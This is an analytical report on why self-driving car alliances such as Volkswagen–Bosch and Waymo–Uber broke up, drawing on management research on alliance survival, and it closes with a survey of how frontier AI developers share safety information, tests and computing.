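GM and Aptiv stopped paying for robotaxis because they had come to expect less from them. A company can also leave an alliance while still confident in the technology, because its alternatives have improved. Volkswagen appears to have left its alliance with Bosch in 2026 because it could buy better driver assistance than the two companies were building. Waymo is loosening its ties with Uber, apparently because it is now big enough to find passengers by itself.

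### Volkswagen and Bosch: buying instead of building

Bosch makes parts and software but not cars, so it never competed with Volkswagen for buyers. Resentment between rival engineers, which the trade press suspected at BMW and Daimler, is therefore unlikely to have caused their split. But Bosch was free to sell the joint software to other carmakers, so Volkswagen was helping to pay for software its rivals could buy.

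Gullapalli (2025) reported in *Bosch and Cariad advance AI for automated driving* that in August 2025 the partners were still adding newer AI methods to their software stack (the programs that together drive the car), which was meant for Level 2 and Level 3. They expected it to be ready for production by mid-2026.

On 30 June 2026, *Volkswagen to end Bosch automated driving alliance* (Vimal, 2026) summarised a report in the German newspaper BILD that Volkswagen planned to leave its alliance with Bosch. The companies confirmed the next day that the alliance was ending, but gave a very different explanation.

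| | The companies' statement (CARIAD) | BILD's report (from Vimal) |
|---|---|---|
| Why it ended | The partners had reached their production milestone | Volkswagen decided the technology was not competitive |
| Effort | Up to 1,500 vehicles collecting data in everyday use | More than 1,000 experts; about €1.5 billion from Volkswagen |
| Result | A system up to Level 2 for small and premium cars, electric or not | Software short of the expected stage of development |
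| Volkswagen's next step | Develop the shared software further | Buy hardware and software from a new partner, with a contract by the end of September 2026 |
| Saving | No figure | Almost €1 billion less planned investment in 2027–2031 |

Evertiq's *Volkswagen weighs ending autonomous driving partnership with Bosch* (2026) notes that BILD relied on anonymous sources. BILD correctly reported that the alliance was ending, so its sources probably knew Volkswagen's plans, but the companies' announcement did not confirm the reported spending or savings. The companies also had reason to make the ending sound amicable, since Bosch is still selling the software and is unlikely to have agreed to a press release calling it uncompetitive.

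A CARIAD spokesperson told BILD that in highly developed assistance systems "the market and technology have developed differently than expected" since the cooperation began, and Bosch agreed with the statement. CARIAD was thus describing a shift in expectations, although the spokesperson did not say what had changed.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Level 2 covers everything from keeping a car in its lane on a motorway to steering it through city traffic while the driver watches. Carmakers call the more advanced kind Level 2++, and BILD reported that Volkswagen thought it had fallen behind in this area. The partners could have finished a sound, ordinary Level 2 system that still didn't match the best on the market. Volkswagen might then use the joint software in cheap cars like the ID.EVERY1 and buy Level 2++ for more expensive ones. This is a guess, and it doesn't fit well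 with a remark by CARIAD's chief executive, Peter Bosch, that his company would build on the joint work with "greater ownership and responsibility".

Bosch's technology chief for cars, Christoph Hartung, said that well-known carmakers around the world had ordered the software and that all the projects were on schedule. He did not name the carmakers. If he is right, the software is good enough for some customers, though perhaps not for the features Volkswagen wanted.

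Level 3 had been half of the target eleven months earlier, but the companies mentioned only "up to Level 2" in the closing announcement and did not explain the change. Huang (2026), in *Volkswagen, Bosch reportedly reassess autonomous driving alliance as market shifts*, linked the review of the alliance to a Level 3 rollout in Europe that was falling short and to the growing influence of Chinese suppliers. BMW and Mercedes-Benz were shelving their own Level 3 systems at about the same time, so Volkswagen may have dropped a feature that few people wanted. But without Level 3, the project was closer to what suppliers were already selling.

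It is unclear whether Volkswagen met its September deadline for a new supplier, or which company it chose. It already had possible suppliers, including Mobileye. Vimal (2026), in *Cariad and Bosch end autonomous driving software partnership*, reports that Volkswagen had expanded its work with Mobileye in 2024. Vimal adds that Volkswagen was under pressure to spend less because of tariffs, weak demand and competition from Chinese carmakers.

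### Why the money already spent did not save the alliance

If BILD's figure is right, Volkswagen had spent about €340 million a year on the alliance. But it had no reason to consider money it had already spent when it decided whether to continue.

The reported saving from buying is just under €200 million a year, but the true figure may be smaller. Suppliers often charge per-car fees, which a carmaker may count as production costs rather than investment. At a hypothetical €100 per car, the fees on two million cars a year would cancel out the saving. Even so, Volkswagen might prefer to buy, because it would pay most of the cost only as it sold cars, and the supplier would bear more of the risk of delay.

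The worked example above, which also uses invented numbers, helps explain why Volkswagen might leave so late. In that example, if a supplier had the same 50 per cent chance of success as the partners, joint work was never the best choice, whatever the market value. But the example assumed that nobody had spent anything yet. Partners who are halfway through building their own system have an advantage over the supplier, because they have to pay only for the second half.

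Suppose a working system is worth 7.5 and finishing it jointly costs each partner 1.2. Each partner then gets 0.4 × 7.5 − 1.2 = 1.8 from finishing jointly and 0.3 × 7.5 − 0.5 = 1.75 from buying. Finishing alone also yields 1.75, so the partners have a slight reason to stay together.

Now suppose that the supplier's system has been on the road for a year and its chance of working well in the customer's cars has risen from 50 to 80 per cent. A buyer still keeps 60 per cent of the value, so buying now yields 0.8 × 0.6 × 7.5 − 0.5 = 3.1. Each partner does better to abandon the half-finished joint system and buy, even though the market's value hasn't changed and their own work has gone no worse than planned. A joint project can therefore become uncompetitive just because another company has made a rival product less risky.

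By 2026 several suppliers had driving software in cars on sale. Mercedes used Nvidia's, and BMW used a system it had developed with Qualcomm. Volkswagen could test such products before paying for them, but it could only estimate how good the next version of its own software would be.

Bosch's right to sell to other carmakers also gave Volkswagen less reason to stay. In the worked example, a joint developer keeps 80 per cent of the system's value because one rival has the same system. If Bosch sold the software to most of the industry, Volkswagen might keep no more than 60 per cent, the same as a buyer. It would then have paid 2.4 from the start for roughly what a customer gets for 0.5.

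Volkswagen got things an ordinary customer would not, including a copy of the software, the data, and a say in the design. It could also expect Bosch's other sales to help pay for maintaining the software. These advantages would have mattered most if Volkswagen had wanted to keep improving the system itself. If BILD is right about the plan to buy, Volkswagen will make less use of them.

### Volkswagen and Aurora: a buyer's market in 2019

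Volkswagen had left a partner for a better offer before. It ended its arrangement with Aurora in June 2019 and joined Ford as an owner of Argo a month later.

The Drive's *Shifting Alliances Hint At New Balance Of Power In Autonomous Cars* describes a single week in which Fiat Chrysler agreed to work with Aurora on commercial vehicles, the Financial Times reported that Volkswagen was leaving Aurora to negotiate with Argo, and Hyundai and Kia invested in Aurora alongside Amazon. Volkswagen confirmed that its partnership with Aurora had ended, but the explanation for why it left comes from the press.

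Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the article, thought that carmakers had gained the upper hand. People in the industry had once expected Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, to dictate terms to carmakers and reduce them to hardware suppliers. Instead, several former Google engineers founded companies that competed for carmakers' business. Volkswagen was well placed to compare them, because it was also funding AID, its own developer, and working with Mobileye in Israel.

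With Argo, Volkswagen could own part of the developer, merge AID into it, and split the cost with Ford, its existing partner on vans. It had none of these options as Aurora's customer. Niedermeyer also suggested that Volkswagen feared a combination of GM and Toyota, its two largest rivals, but he admitted this was speculation.

Volkswagen left Aurora for another form of cooperation, and not because it expected more from driverless cars. Launch dates were slipping and carmakers were worried about a downturn, which made sharing the cost more attractive. Volkswagen's exit therefore fits the lower part of the participation range, where joint work beats building alone because the market is too small to justify the full cost.

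Aurora lost a prominent customer, but it had just raised $600 million and still had Hyundai and Fiat Chrysler. Argo had two owners and closed soon after one withdrew. A developer that sells to several companies can more easily survive losing one, though it also has less power to keep any of them.

### GM and Lyft: two companies that wanted the same passengers

GM and Lyft never announced an end to the alliance they formed in 2016, and they did not publicly blame each other when their network of driverless cars failed to open. The reason for the breakup has to be inferred from what each company did next, so it is less certain than in the other cases.

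GM also took control of Cruise in 2016, which gave it its own self-driving system. By November 2017, GM was promising investors robotaxi fleets in 2019 and, eventually, several hundred thousand dollars from each car.

Forecasts like this made sharing fares with a ride-hailing company look expensive. Suppose a car brought in $300,000 over its life and Lyft took a quarter of the fares (a hypothetical rate). Lyft would collect $75,000, more than twice the $30,000 or so that GM received for an ordinary car. GM might pay this for access to Lyft's passengers if it expected only a small market, but once it expected a very large one, it had a strong reason to find passengers itself.

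Lyft, by contrast, wanted as many kinds of driverless car as possible on its app, so that no single developer could dictate terms. It signed with Waymo in 2017 and later carried passengers in cars from Argo and Motional. The alliance with GM was not exclusive, so neither company had to break a contract to pursue its own plans.

If this reading is correct, rising expectations led the two companies to split before anyone had a robotaxi business to divide. Those expectations were also wrong, as GM did not open its fleets in 2019 and stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis five years later.

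### Waymo and Uber: outgrowing a partner

Waymo's dispute with Uber is a better test, because Waymo has a working service and its co-chief executive has publicly explained the decision. Waymo had accused Uber of stealing trade secrets, and the two fought a bruising legal battle before starting a joint pilot in Phoenix in 2023 (CBS News, *Waymo robotaxis coming to Austin and Atlanta next year via Uber app*).

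Waymo (2024) announced in September that its cars would also serve Austin and Atlanta, where people could book them only through Uber. Uber would send the cars to passengers, clean them and repair them, while Waymo would remain responsible for the driving system and roadside assistance. Riders could not order a Waymo specifically, but according to the companies' joint release, a person who requested an ordinary Uber ride might get a driverless car for suitable trips.

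Waymo had already built the technology, so this was neither joint development nor a carmaker's supply deal. Uber provided customers and depots. Waymo still faced the same kind of choice as in the worked example, because it gave up some of its earnings to save the cost of finding customers and setting up depots itself.

The arrangement worked for a while. By April 2026 Waymo had 300 cars in Austin, and its service area there had grown from 40 to 130 square miles in about a year, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026). But Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal* noted that Waymo had not announced any new city on Uber's app since the Atlanta launch in June 2025. Waymo had instead opened in six more cities with its own app.

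The partnership then began to shrink:

- In mid-2026 Waymo's cars disappeared from Uber's app in Phoenix after three years, as Popa (2026), in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix*, reported.
- On 24 July Uber confirmed that Waymo had given notice. Waymo would start offering rides through its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, which would end Uber's exclusive access there. Uber's shares fell by more than four per cent that day, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*.
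- On 4 November Bloomberg published an interview in which Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, confirmed the plan and gave her reasons.

Waymo has confirmed only an end to its exclusivity with Uber, and its cars will stay on Uber's app until at least May 2028, when the contract runs out. Some headlines went further, such as Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). A complete exit is still unconfirmed. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo plans independent Austin and Atlanta robo-taxi entry in January 2028* attributes that claim to the Financial Times, which wrote in July that Waymo had discussed leaving. In November Uber said it would keep hosting Waymo's cars for as long as the two had an agreement, according to Ubergizmo's *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028* (2026). Neither company has said what will happen after May 2028.

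### Why Waymo no longer needs Uber as much

Mawakana told Bloomberg that Waymo had taken partners in its early days "because we didn't have the scale". Uber riders could not tell whether they would get a Waymo, which she called "a little bit of a crapshoot". She said people who knew Waymo's app from San Francisco wanted the same service elsewhere, and that it was important for Waymo to have a direct relationship with them.

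A service that mixes driverless cars with human drivers is useful to a developer with few cars. If a driverless car is too far away, Uber sends a human driver, while a small fleet with its own app would leave the customer waiting. As its fleet grows, Waymo can serve more of these customers itself, and the mixing becomes a nuisance to those who want a driverless car. Uber told Bloomberg that it was Waymo's choice not to let customers request one. If so, Waymo could have fixed part of the problem without leaving.

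As Waymo grows, giving Uber a share of fares can become more expensive than doing Uber's work itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that finding passengers and running depots in a city would cost Waymo $10 million a year, while Uber does both for 20 per cent of fares. At an average fare of $20, Uber receives $4 per ride. Using Uber is then cheaper up to 2.5 million rides a year, or about 48,000 a week, and more expensive above that, because Uber's total fee rises with every ride while the cost of doing the work in-house is fixed. For the same reason, a partner in the worked example leaves above the upper end of the participation range.

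However, much of Waymo's growth came from adding cities. In September 2024 it gave 100,000 rides a week in three cities, or about 33,000 per city. By November 2026 it gave more than 500,000 a week in 14 cities, or about 36,000 per city. These are averages, and San Francisco probably has far more rides than a city where service has just started.

Each city Waymo adds makes it cheaper to do without Uber in the next one, because more people already have Waymo's app and know the brand. If that halved the cost of going alone to $5 million, the break-even point would fall to about 24,000 rides a week. At 36,000 rides a week, Waymo would have chosen Uber at the old cost and its own app at the new one. This explanation fits Mawakana's remark about customers from San Francisco better than one based only on busier streets.

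The two companies were also quarrelling and lobbying against each other. *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), IT之家's Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, reports that Waymo complained about Uber's routes and the cleanliness of the cars, and that Uber complained about limits on how it could deploy them. Uber had proposed requiring human drivers for at least 85 per cent of trips on ride-hailing platforms during a three-year pilot in New Jersey, while Waymo favoured high licence fees for new robotaxi operators. These details come second-hand from unnamed sources.

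The quarrels may have hastened Waymo's decision, but they are unlikely to be the whole reason. Waymo also wants to deal with its customers directly. If poor service had been the only problem, it could have replaced Uber with another ride-hailing app. It still uses other companies to help run its fleet of roughly 4,000 cars, so it has not rejected partnerships in general.

### How rising prospects divide the partners

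When expectations fall, both partners usually have less reason to continue, and Volkswagen's withdrawal from Argo shows how one partner can follow the other out. Rising expectations affect the partners differently if one is stronger. Uber presumably wanted to keep its exclusive access, which its shareholders evidently valued.

Suppose, in the worked example, that the stronger partner has a 60 per cent chance of building a working system alone and the weaker one has 40 per cent, while joint work still succeeds half the time and the other numbers stay the same. If V is the value of a working system, the stronger partner gains 0.6V − 4 alone and 0.4V − 2.4 jointly, so it prefers to leave once V is above 8, compared with 16 for equal partners. The weaker partner gains 0.4V − 4 alone, so it does better with joint work at every value of V.

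The alliance therefore suits both partners only when V is between 6 and 8. The range is wider if the stronger partner's skill carries over to the joint work. For example, if joint work also succeeded 60 per cent of the time, the stronger partner would stay until V reached about 13.

The weaker partner can sometimes pay the stronger one to stay. If V is 12, each partner gains 2.4 jointly, while alone the stronger would gain 3.2 and the weaker 0.8. A payment of 1 from the weaker to the stronger would leave them with 1.4 and 3.4 respectively, so both would do better than if they parted. Such payments can work up to a V of 16, where the partners' combined gain is the same apart as together. The calculation leaves out competition between them after a split, which would usually make parting less attractive to both.

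Uber may have been able to offer Waymo a larger share of the fares, though it is not known whether it did. It could not easily offer the direct relationship with riders that Mawakana said Waymo wanted, because Uber's own business depends on people opening its app when they need a ride. GM and Lyft probably faced the same obstacle. A payment can compensate a partner for a higher cost, but it is much harder to agree on a price for customers that both companies want to build their business on.

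Uber's contract still gave it some protection. Waymo gave notice in July 2026, almost a year and a half before it can open its own app in the two cities. Uber said the end of exclusivity would let it bring in other driverless cars there. Its partners already include Wayve, WeRide, Amazon's Zoox and Hyundai's Motional, according to Morningstar's *Uber Robotaxi Leader to Depart Next Month* (2026). None of them has a service on the scale of Waymo's, and Uber has until January 2028 to find out whether they can replace it.

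## How often alliances end and which kinds last

Every self-driving alliance described so far has ended, stalled, changed hands or, in the case of Waymo and Uber, begun to shrink. That record is hard to judge without knowing how long alliances usually last. For decades, management researchers have counted how many alliances end, mostly in other industries.

### How many alliances survive

Lunnan and Haugland (2002), in *Survival, Short-Term and Long-Term Performance of Strategic Alliances*, followed 100 contractual alliances of Norwegian engineering companies. Five years after the first survey, 34 had ended, 25 of them before the agreement was complete. Managers said that the firms had never really managed to cooperate, that the alliance had come to seem unimportant, or that another company had bought one of the partners.

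Alliances were less likely to end abruptly if they were already several years old at the first survey or if managers considered them important to their firm's future. Equipment and skills that a company had acquired specially for the alliance made no measurable difference, which is a little surprising because one would expect such investments to make partners reluctant to leave.

The figure of 34 is probably too low for alliances in general, because the researchers asked each company about its most important alliance and the survey excluded any that had already collapsed.

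Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal (2006), in *Direct Competition, Number of Partners and the Longevity of Stakes*, traced 82 stakes that Spanish firms had taken in joint ventures (jointly owned companies) formed between 1986 and 1992. By February 2002, joint ownership had ended in 54 cases. The venture had closed in 24, the firm had sold its share in 25, and the firm had bought out its partners in 5. Only 99 of the 609 questionnaires came back, so these figures are rough too.

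Two-thirds of the Spanish stakes had ended, compared with one-third of the Norwegian alliances, but the Spanish firms had had nine to sixteen years to leave. If the same share of those remaining ended every year, both studies would imply a rate of about 8 per cent a year and an average life of about twelve years.

Other researchers give higher figures. Lunnan and Haugland cite a dissolution rate of about 50 per cent from Park and Ungson's 1997 study of 186 joint ventures, *The effect of national culture, organizational complementarity, and economic motivation*. A doctoral thesis, *Antecedents and Consequences of Unplanned Alliance Terminations* (2018), reports that more than half of alliances end prematurely. Such figures mean little without the period they cover. At 8 per cent a year, half of all alliances would have ended after a little over eight years.

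Seven of the eight self-driving alliances have a definite end or change of control (GM and Lyft never announced one). Those seven lasted about three and a half years on average from the first announcement. Age explains part of the gap, since a constant rate doesn't account for alliances being more likely to end at some ages than at others. *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (Park and Russo, 1996) found that joint ventures in electronics failed most often in the middle of their lives. Even allowing for this, the self-driving alliances were short-lived.

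### Whether rivals part more often

Most of the evidence suggests that alliances between rivals are more likely to end. Park and Russo found that a venture was significantly less likely to survive if its partners competed outside it. In Park and Ungson's sample, rivalry and the threat of opportunism predicted dissolution better than organisational differences between the partners did. Cultural distance had no general effect, and American–Japanese ventures even outlasted purely American ones.

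The Spanish study adds a condition. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal estimated the hazard of withdrawal, which is the chance that a firm leaves in a given month if it has not left already. They counted partners as competitors if all of them belonged to the same narrowly defined industry. Their estimates imply that each additional partner changed the hazard as follows:

| Type of venture | Effect of one more partner on the hazard |
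|---|---|
| Partners from different industries | About 6% higher |
| All partners competitors | About 8% lower |
| All competitors, and the venture does its own marketing | About 25% lower |
| All competitors, but the venture does no marketing | About 4% lower, which could be chance |

Larger groups are harder to coordinate, so ventures between unrelated companies do worse as they add partners. Among competitors, a large group can reach a scale no member could match alone, which gives each a reason to stay. Marketing helps ventures last because partners that sell through the venture have less to fight over afterwards. Overall, rivals left sooner than other partners only when there were fewer than four of them.

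The three alliances between direct rivals (BMW and Daimler, Ford and Volkswagen, and GM and Honda) lasted 3.6 years on average, slightly longer than the 3.4 years for the other four alliances with a clear end. All three were pairs, and BMW and Daimler meant to sell their results separately, so on the Spanish evidence they should have broken up sooner than alliances between companies that did not compete directly. Seven cases can't overturn studies of much larger samples, but they do suggest that rivalry is not the main reason self-driving alliances were so short.

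*Learning from competing partners* (Dussauge, Garrette and Mitchell, 2000) compared "scale" alliances, in which competitors contribute similar capabilities, with "link" alliances, in which they contribute different ones. Partners were more likely to reorganise or take over link alliances, while scale alliances more often continued unchanged. The two types were equally likely to shut down, and did so at similar ages.

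The self-driving record fits this fairly well. BMW and Daimler had similar engineering departments, and they simply ended their alliance. Honda added money and vehicle design to Cruise's software, and GM ended up owning all of Cruise. Hyundai bought control of Motional, which looks like the same pattern, although Hyundai and its partner Aptiv were not competitors.

### What famous breakups leave out

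The eight alliances are a poor sample of car industry cooperation. They are well known because large companies publicized their launch and most ended in public. A fair estimate of how often such alliances fail would also include those that received little coverage.

*Automotive alliances in times of technological uncertainty* (Carrillo, Vallejo and Gomis, 2024) lists 309 alliances among 253 firms, collected from trade and business publications between 2018 and 2023. Ford took part in 30 of them, BMW in 23, Toyota in 22 and Volkswagen in 20. Argo therefore accounts for very few of Ford's alliances.

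About 44 per cent of the alliances in the collection linked car companies with information technology firms, and about 32 per cent linked car companies with one another. Roughly 30 per cent were meant to build technological knowledge, and about as many to make manufacturing greener. The rest were meant to provide services or manage supply risks. About 65 per cent had only two members, and 12 per cent had more than five.

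Carrillo and his colleagues did not record which alliances ended, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their data. They also included mergers and acquisitions, and could count only alliances that had been made public. Without a rate for the whole industry, it is unclear whether self-driving was an unusually bad field for cooperation. It was if most of the 309 alliances are still going, but if most have ended, the self-driving alliances were fairly normal.

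The eight cases are also not independent. The partners signed all eight deals within about six years and around the same technology, and most of the alliances ran into the same delays. Volkswagen was in three of them. Eight failures with a common cause are weaker evidence about alliances elsewhere than eight unrelated failures would be.

Finally, companies choose their partners. Rivals that expected to quarrel presumably never formed alliances, so those that did were probably more compatible. This would make alliances between competitors look safer in the studies than they would be for two rivals picked at random.

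### When an ending is not a failure

An alliance may also end for good reasons, so counting endings can overstate failure. In his 1987 article *Joint Venture Instability: Is it a Problem?*, the business scholar Benjamin Gomes-Casseres argued that a venture may close because it has done its job, or because one partner has learned enough to continue alone. The owners may also reasonably change their shares as their needs change. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal cite the article when they criticise early researchers for treating duration as a simple measure of performance.

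Their own figures support the objection. In 30 of the 54 Spanish withdrawals, a stake changed hands and the venture did not have to close. The Norwegian figures support it less, because only 9 of the 34 endings came after the partners had completed what they had agreed to do.

The 2018 thesis found that when a company with many alliances announced an unplanned ending, its share price tended to rise more than the market would predict. Investors apparently thought the company had better uses for its money. But they were judging only one partner, and an ending that pleases its shareholders can be very expensive for the other company's.

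The objection holds for some self-driving alliances. Aptiv sold part of its stake in Motional to Hyundai at a good price and kept a smaller one. That is close to the ideal outcome described in Kogut's article in Chief Executive, in which one partner buys the venture and the other takes a capital gain. Volvo Cars and Veoneer each kept the part of Zenuity it wanted, and Volkswagen and Bosch finished some usable software. But no one reached the original aim on schedule, and BMW and Daimler announced no joint product. A fair test is whether the partners got what they signed up for, and by that test the record is still poor.

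### Learning races and private benefits

Two well-known theories explain why alliances tend to be unstable even when the joint work goes well. Both start from the idea that companies use alliances to learn.

Gary Hamel, a management scholar, studied nine international alliances in detail for *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances* (1991). He describes how a company may use an alliance to learn its partner's skills and strengthen its position both inside and outside the alliance. The company that learns faster comes to need its partner less, so it gains bargaining power and can demand better terms or leave. A breakup may then be a success for one side, which is one reason Hamel doubted that an alliance's length was a good measure of its success.

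Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, explained this through the partners' incentives. *The Scope of Alliances* (Khanna, 1998) defines common benefits as those all participants share and private benefits as those only some receive. A firm earns private benefits by applying what it learns in the alliance to its other businesses. The higher its private benefits are relative to its common ones, the more it behaves like a competitor inside the alliance.

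Suppose, as an invented example, that two partners will each earn 10 from a joint product once both have learned what they need. Partner A could also earn 20 by using the knowledge in its other products, while partner B could earn only 2 that way. A's ratio of private to common benefits is 2, and B's is 0.2. If A learns faster, and waiting for B to catch up would cost it 12, A will leave, because it keeps the 20 either way and would be paying 12 to get 10. B then loses its 10. If B expects this, it has a reason to learn faster or to stop teaching A.

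A firm's opportunities outside an alliance therefore affect how it behaves inside it. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria measure this with "relative scope", roughly the share of a firm's business that the alliance covers. A firm with low relative scope has many other places to use what it learns.

Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, thought the framework's reliance on simple economic models left it somewhat disconnected from how people manage alliances. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020), in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, built a model in which partners race in some cases and help each other in others. A firm may even make its own operations easier for its partner to understand, because the alliance is worth little to either firm if neither learns.

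Neither theory explains much of the self-driving record. In the alliance between Daimler and BMW, Daimler would have been the partner more likely to race to learn. It said in 2019 that it could use automated driving in cars, vans, buses and lorries, as Borgmann reported in the joint release. BMW made only cars and motorcycles, so Daimler's private benefits were probably larger. But the partners stopped after less than a year, before there was much to learn, and they blamed cost and timing. At Argo, the joint company did the learning, and when it closed, Ford gained the skills by hiring its engineers.

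The private-benefits explanation fits the alliance between Volkswagen and Bosch better, since Bosch could sell the joint software to Volkswagen's competitors. But according to the press reports, Volkswagen wanted to leave and planned to buy the technology from another company, which a firm that had won a learning race would not need to do.

The alliance between Waymo and Uber comes closest to fitting Hamel's account. Waymo relied on Uber for customers and depots while it was small, and it now plans to serve riders itself. But it seems to have learned how to do that more from running its own app in San Francisco than from Uber. Both theories are about alliances in which a partner can take away something valuable, but most of the self-driving partners left because the technology was late or expensive, or because another company had a better version.

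### New chief executives

Another explanation is that alliances depend on the people who made them. A new chief executive has no personal stake in a predecessor's deal and can end it without admitting a mistake. BMW, Daimler, Ford and Volkswagen all changed chief executives between the first announcement and the breakup.

| Alliance | Company | Chief executive at signing | Chief executive at breakup |
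|---|---|---|---|
| BMW–Daimler | BMW | Harald Krüger | Oliver Zipse, from August 2019 |
| BMW–Daimler | Daimler | Dieter Zetsche (memorandum), Ola Källenius (contract) | Ola Källenius, from May 2019 |
| Ford–Volkswagen (Argo) | Ford | Jim Hackett | Jim Farley, from October 2020 |
| Ford–Volkswagen (Argo) | Volkswagen | Herbert Diess | Oliver Blume, from September 2022 |

The alliance between Renault-Nissan and Mercedes-Benz may also have weakened because its leaders left. The companies agreed in 2010 to share cars and factories, and their chief executives, Carlos Ghosn and Dieter Zetsche, appeared before the press together every year to present the next steps. After both men had left, the partners ended one joint project after another. Autocar's *Inside the industry* asks whether the departures caused the split or only coincided with it, and adds that most people would call the split inevitable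 because ambitions had changed.

The two self-driving alliances weaken the explanation that new leaders end alliances to clear out old commitments. Källenius had promoted the BMW alliance as Daimler's head of research, was chief executive when the company signed the contract, and was still in charge when the alliance stopped. At BMW, Fröhlich praised the deal in 2019 and later defended the decision to end it. At Ford, Farley funded Argo for two years before he gave up on it. His predecessor, Hackett, had inherited Argo from Mark Fields and expanded it. Volkswagen's Blume fits the explanation best, since he had been in the job for less than two months, but Ford had already decided to leave.

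Several alliances also ended under the same executives who had formed them. Mary Barra ran GM when it brought Honda into Cruise and when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Kevin Clark led Aptiv when its equal partnership with Hyundai began and when it ended. Håkan Samuelsson of Volvo Cars and Jan Carlson, who led Autoliv and then Veoneer, founded Zenuity together and later divided it.

Those three alliances lasted 4.7 years on average. The four in which the company that left had changed its chief executive (the two in the table, and Volkswagen's with Aurora and Bosch) lasted 2.6 years on average. This is weak evidence that alliances end sooner under a new chief executive, because the numbers are tiny and Volkswagen was a partner in three of the four. Trouble in an alliance could also lead to a change of chief executive, or both could have a common cause. Volkswagen's long trouble with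 its software, for example, contributed to Diess's departure and gave the company reason to rethink its software partnerships.

Changes of manager lower in the company may matter too. In the Norwegian survey, alliances still running after five years were doing worse if the responding firm had replaced the manager responsible for them. A change of manager at the partner firm made no difference. New leaders probably affect when an alliance ends and how carefully it is managed until then, but they explain less about why so many companies reached the same decision, whether or not their leaders had changed.

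### Cooperation that lasted

Some of the same companies have cooperated for much longer on other things. Audi, BMW and Daimler bought the mapping company HERE in 2015, and it was still jointly owned a decade later. Intel, Bosch and Continental also bought shares, and in 2020 the Japanese companies Mitsubishi Corporation and NTT together took 30 per cent. In January 2025 HERE signed a ten-year, $1 billion cloud computing contract with Amazon, which suggests that its owners were not about to close it.

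The safety white paper of July 2019 set out methods for showing that Level 3 and Level 4 cars are safe. Borgmann lists its eleven publishers as BMW, Daimler, Aptiv, Audi, Baidu, Continental, Fiat Chrysler, HERE, Infineon, Intel and Volkswagen. BMW and Daimler stopped developing Level 3 and Level 4 cars together less than a year after the paper came out, but the work on methods continued. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) turned the paper into a technical report in 2020 and replaced that report with a fuller specification, ISO/TS 5083, in 2025.

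In the newest example, eleven companies, including BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Bosch, agreed in June 2025 through the German carmakers' association, the VDA, to develop basic vehicle software as open source, which anyone may use and change. More companies have joined since. The Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit, hosts the main project, called S-CORE. The software runs beneath the functions a driver notices, which each carmaker builds for itself. The project is too new to judge whether it will last, and it has not yet been through a bad year for the car industry.

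HERE, the white paper and S-CORE cover map data, safety paperwork and basic software, respectively. Few people choose a car for any of these, so a carmaker loses little when a rival has the same. The consultancy BCG recommends sharing these layers of software so that scarce engineers can work on what makes a brand distinctive.

Integration also took little effort. HERE was already a working company with customers when the carmakers bought it, and they did not have to merge it with anything of their own. The white paper's authors only had to agree on a text. Companies using S-CORE do have to adapt their systems to common code, but they can do so one component at a time, when they develop a new car.

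The number of members also matters. When Ford left Argo, Volkswagen would have had to pay twice its previous share to carry on. If eleven companies split a cost equally and one leaves, the bill for each of the others rises by only a tenth. The Spanish results also suggest that extra partners help an alliance like HERE, which sells its own products. They are less encouraging for S-CORE, because among competitors that sold separately the benefit of extra partners was too small to distinguish from chance.

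Some alliances ended even though they covered only a side business. In 2019 BMW and Daimler merged their car-sharing services, which were not central to either brand, into a company called Share Now. In 2022 the business passed to Free2Move, part of the carmaker Stellantis, as Carrillo and colleagues note. Share Now had only two owners, and they had to pay for fleets of cars in many cities, the kind of continuing expense that gives owners regular occasions to reconsider a business.

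This may be the simplest reason the other three lasted. HERE had its own customers, a finished white paper costs nothing to keep, and S-CORE needs a modest number of engineers from each member. A carmaker looking for savings in a bad year would find little to cut in any of them, while Argo and Cruise would be among the first expenses an owner noticed.

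## How frontier AI developers cooperate today

Frontier AI developers already share safety information, software standards and, in some cases, money and computing power. Most of these arrangements cost little and cover things that rarely affect which product customers choose, like the safety white paper and S-CORE in the car industry. The main exception is the deal between Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI has agreed to buy a further $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, two and a half times what Ford's Jim Farley thought the whole industry had spent on Level 4 self-driving.

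| What is shared | Arrangement | Start | Obligations | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety information | Frontier Model Forum agreement, signed by all its members | March 2025 | Voluntary exchange of flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | No public terms |
| Safety tests | OpenAI and Anthropic | Summer 2025 | Each tests the other's models and publishes the results | A single exercise, so nothing to leave |
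| Safety controls | White House accord with six companies | 29 September 2026 | Internal checks, outside audits, board oversight, regular meetings | Voluntary |
| Technical standards | Agentic AI Foundation | December 2025 | Members fund shared open-source projects | A member can withdraw and still use the software |
| Money and computing | Microsoft and OpenAI | 2019, last major revision April 2026 | Licence, payments and computing purchases | Fixed end dates in 2030 and 2032 |
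| Limits on capability | Proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic | November and December 2026 | None yet | No agreement exists |

### Safety information

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes technical reports, runs working groups on biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and helps pay outside researchers through its AI Safety Fund.

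Its most practical product is an agreement to exchange confidential information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff spent about a year settling the scope with the members' experts and lawyers. BMW and Daimler had done this the other way round, announcing their alliance before their experts could talk in detail. The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, describes:

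- Flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and who may be behind them.
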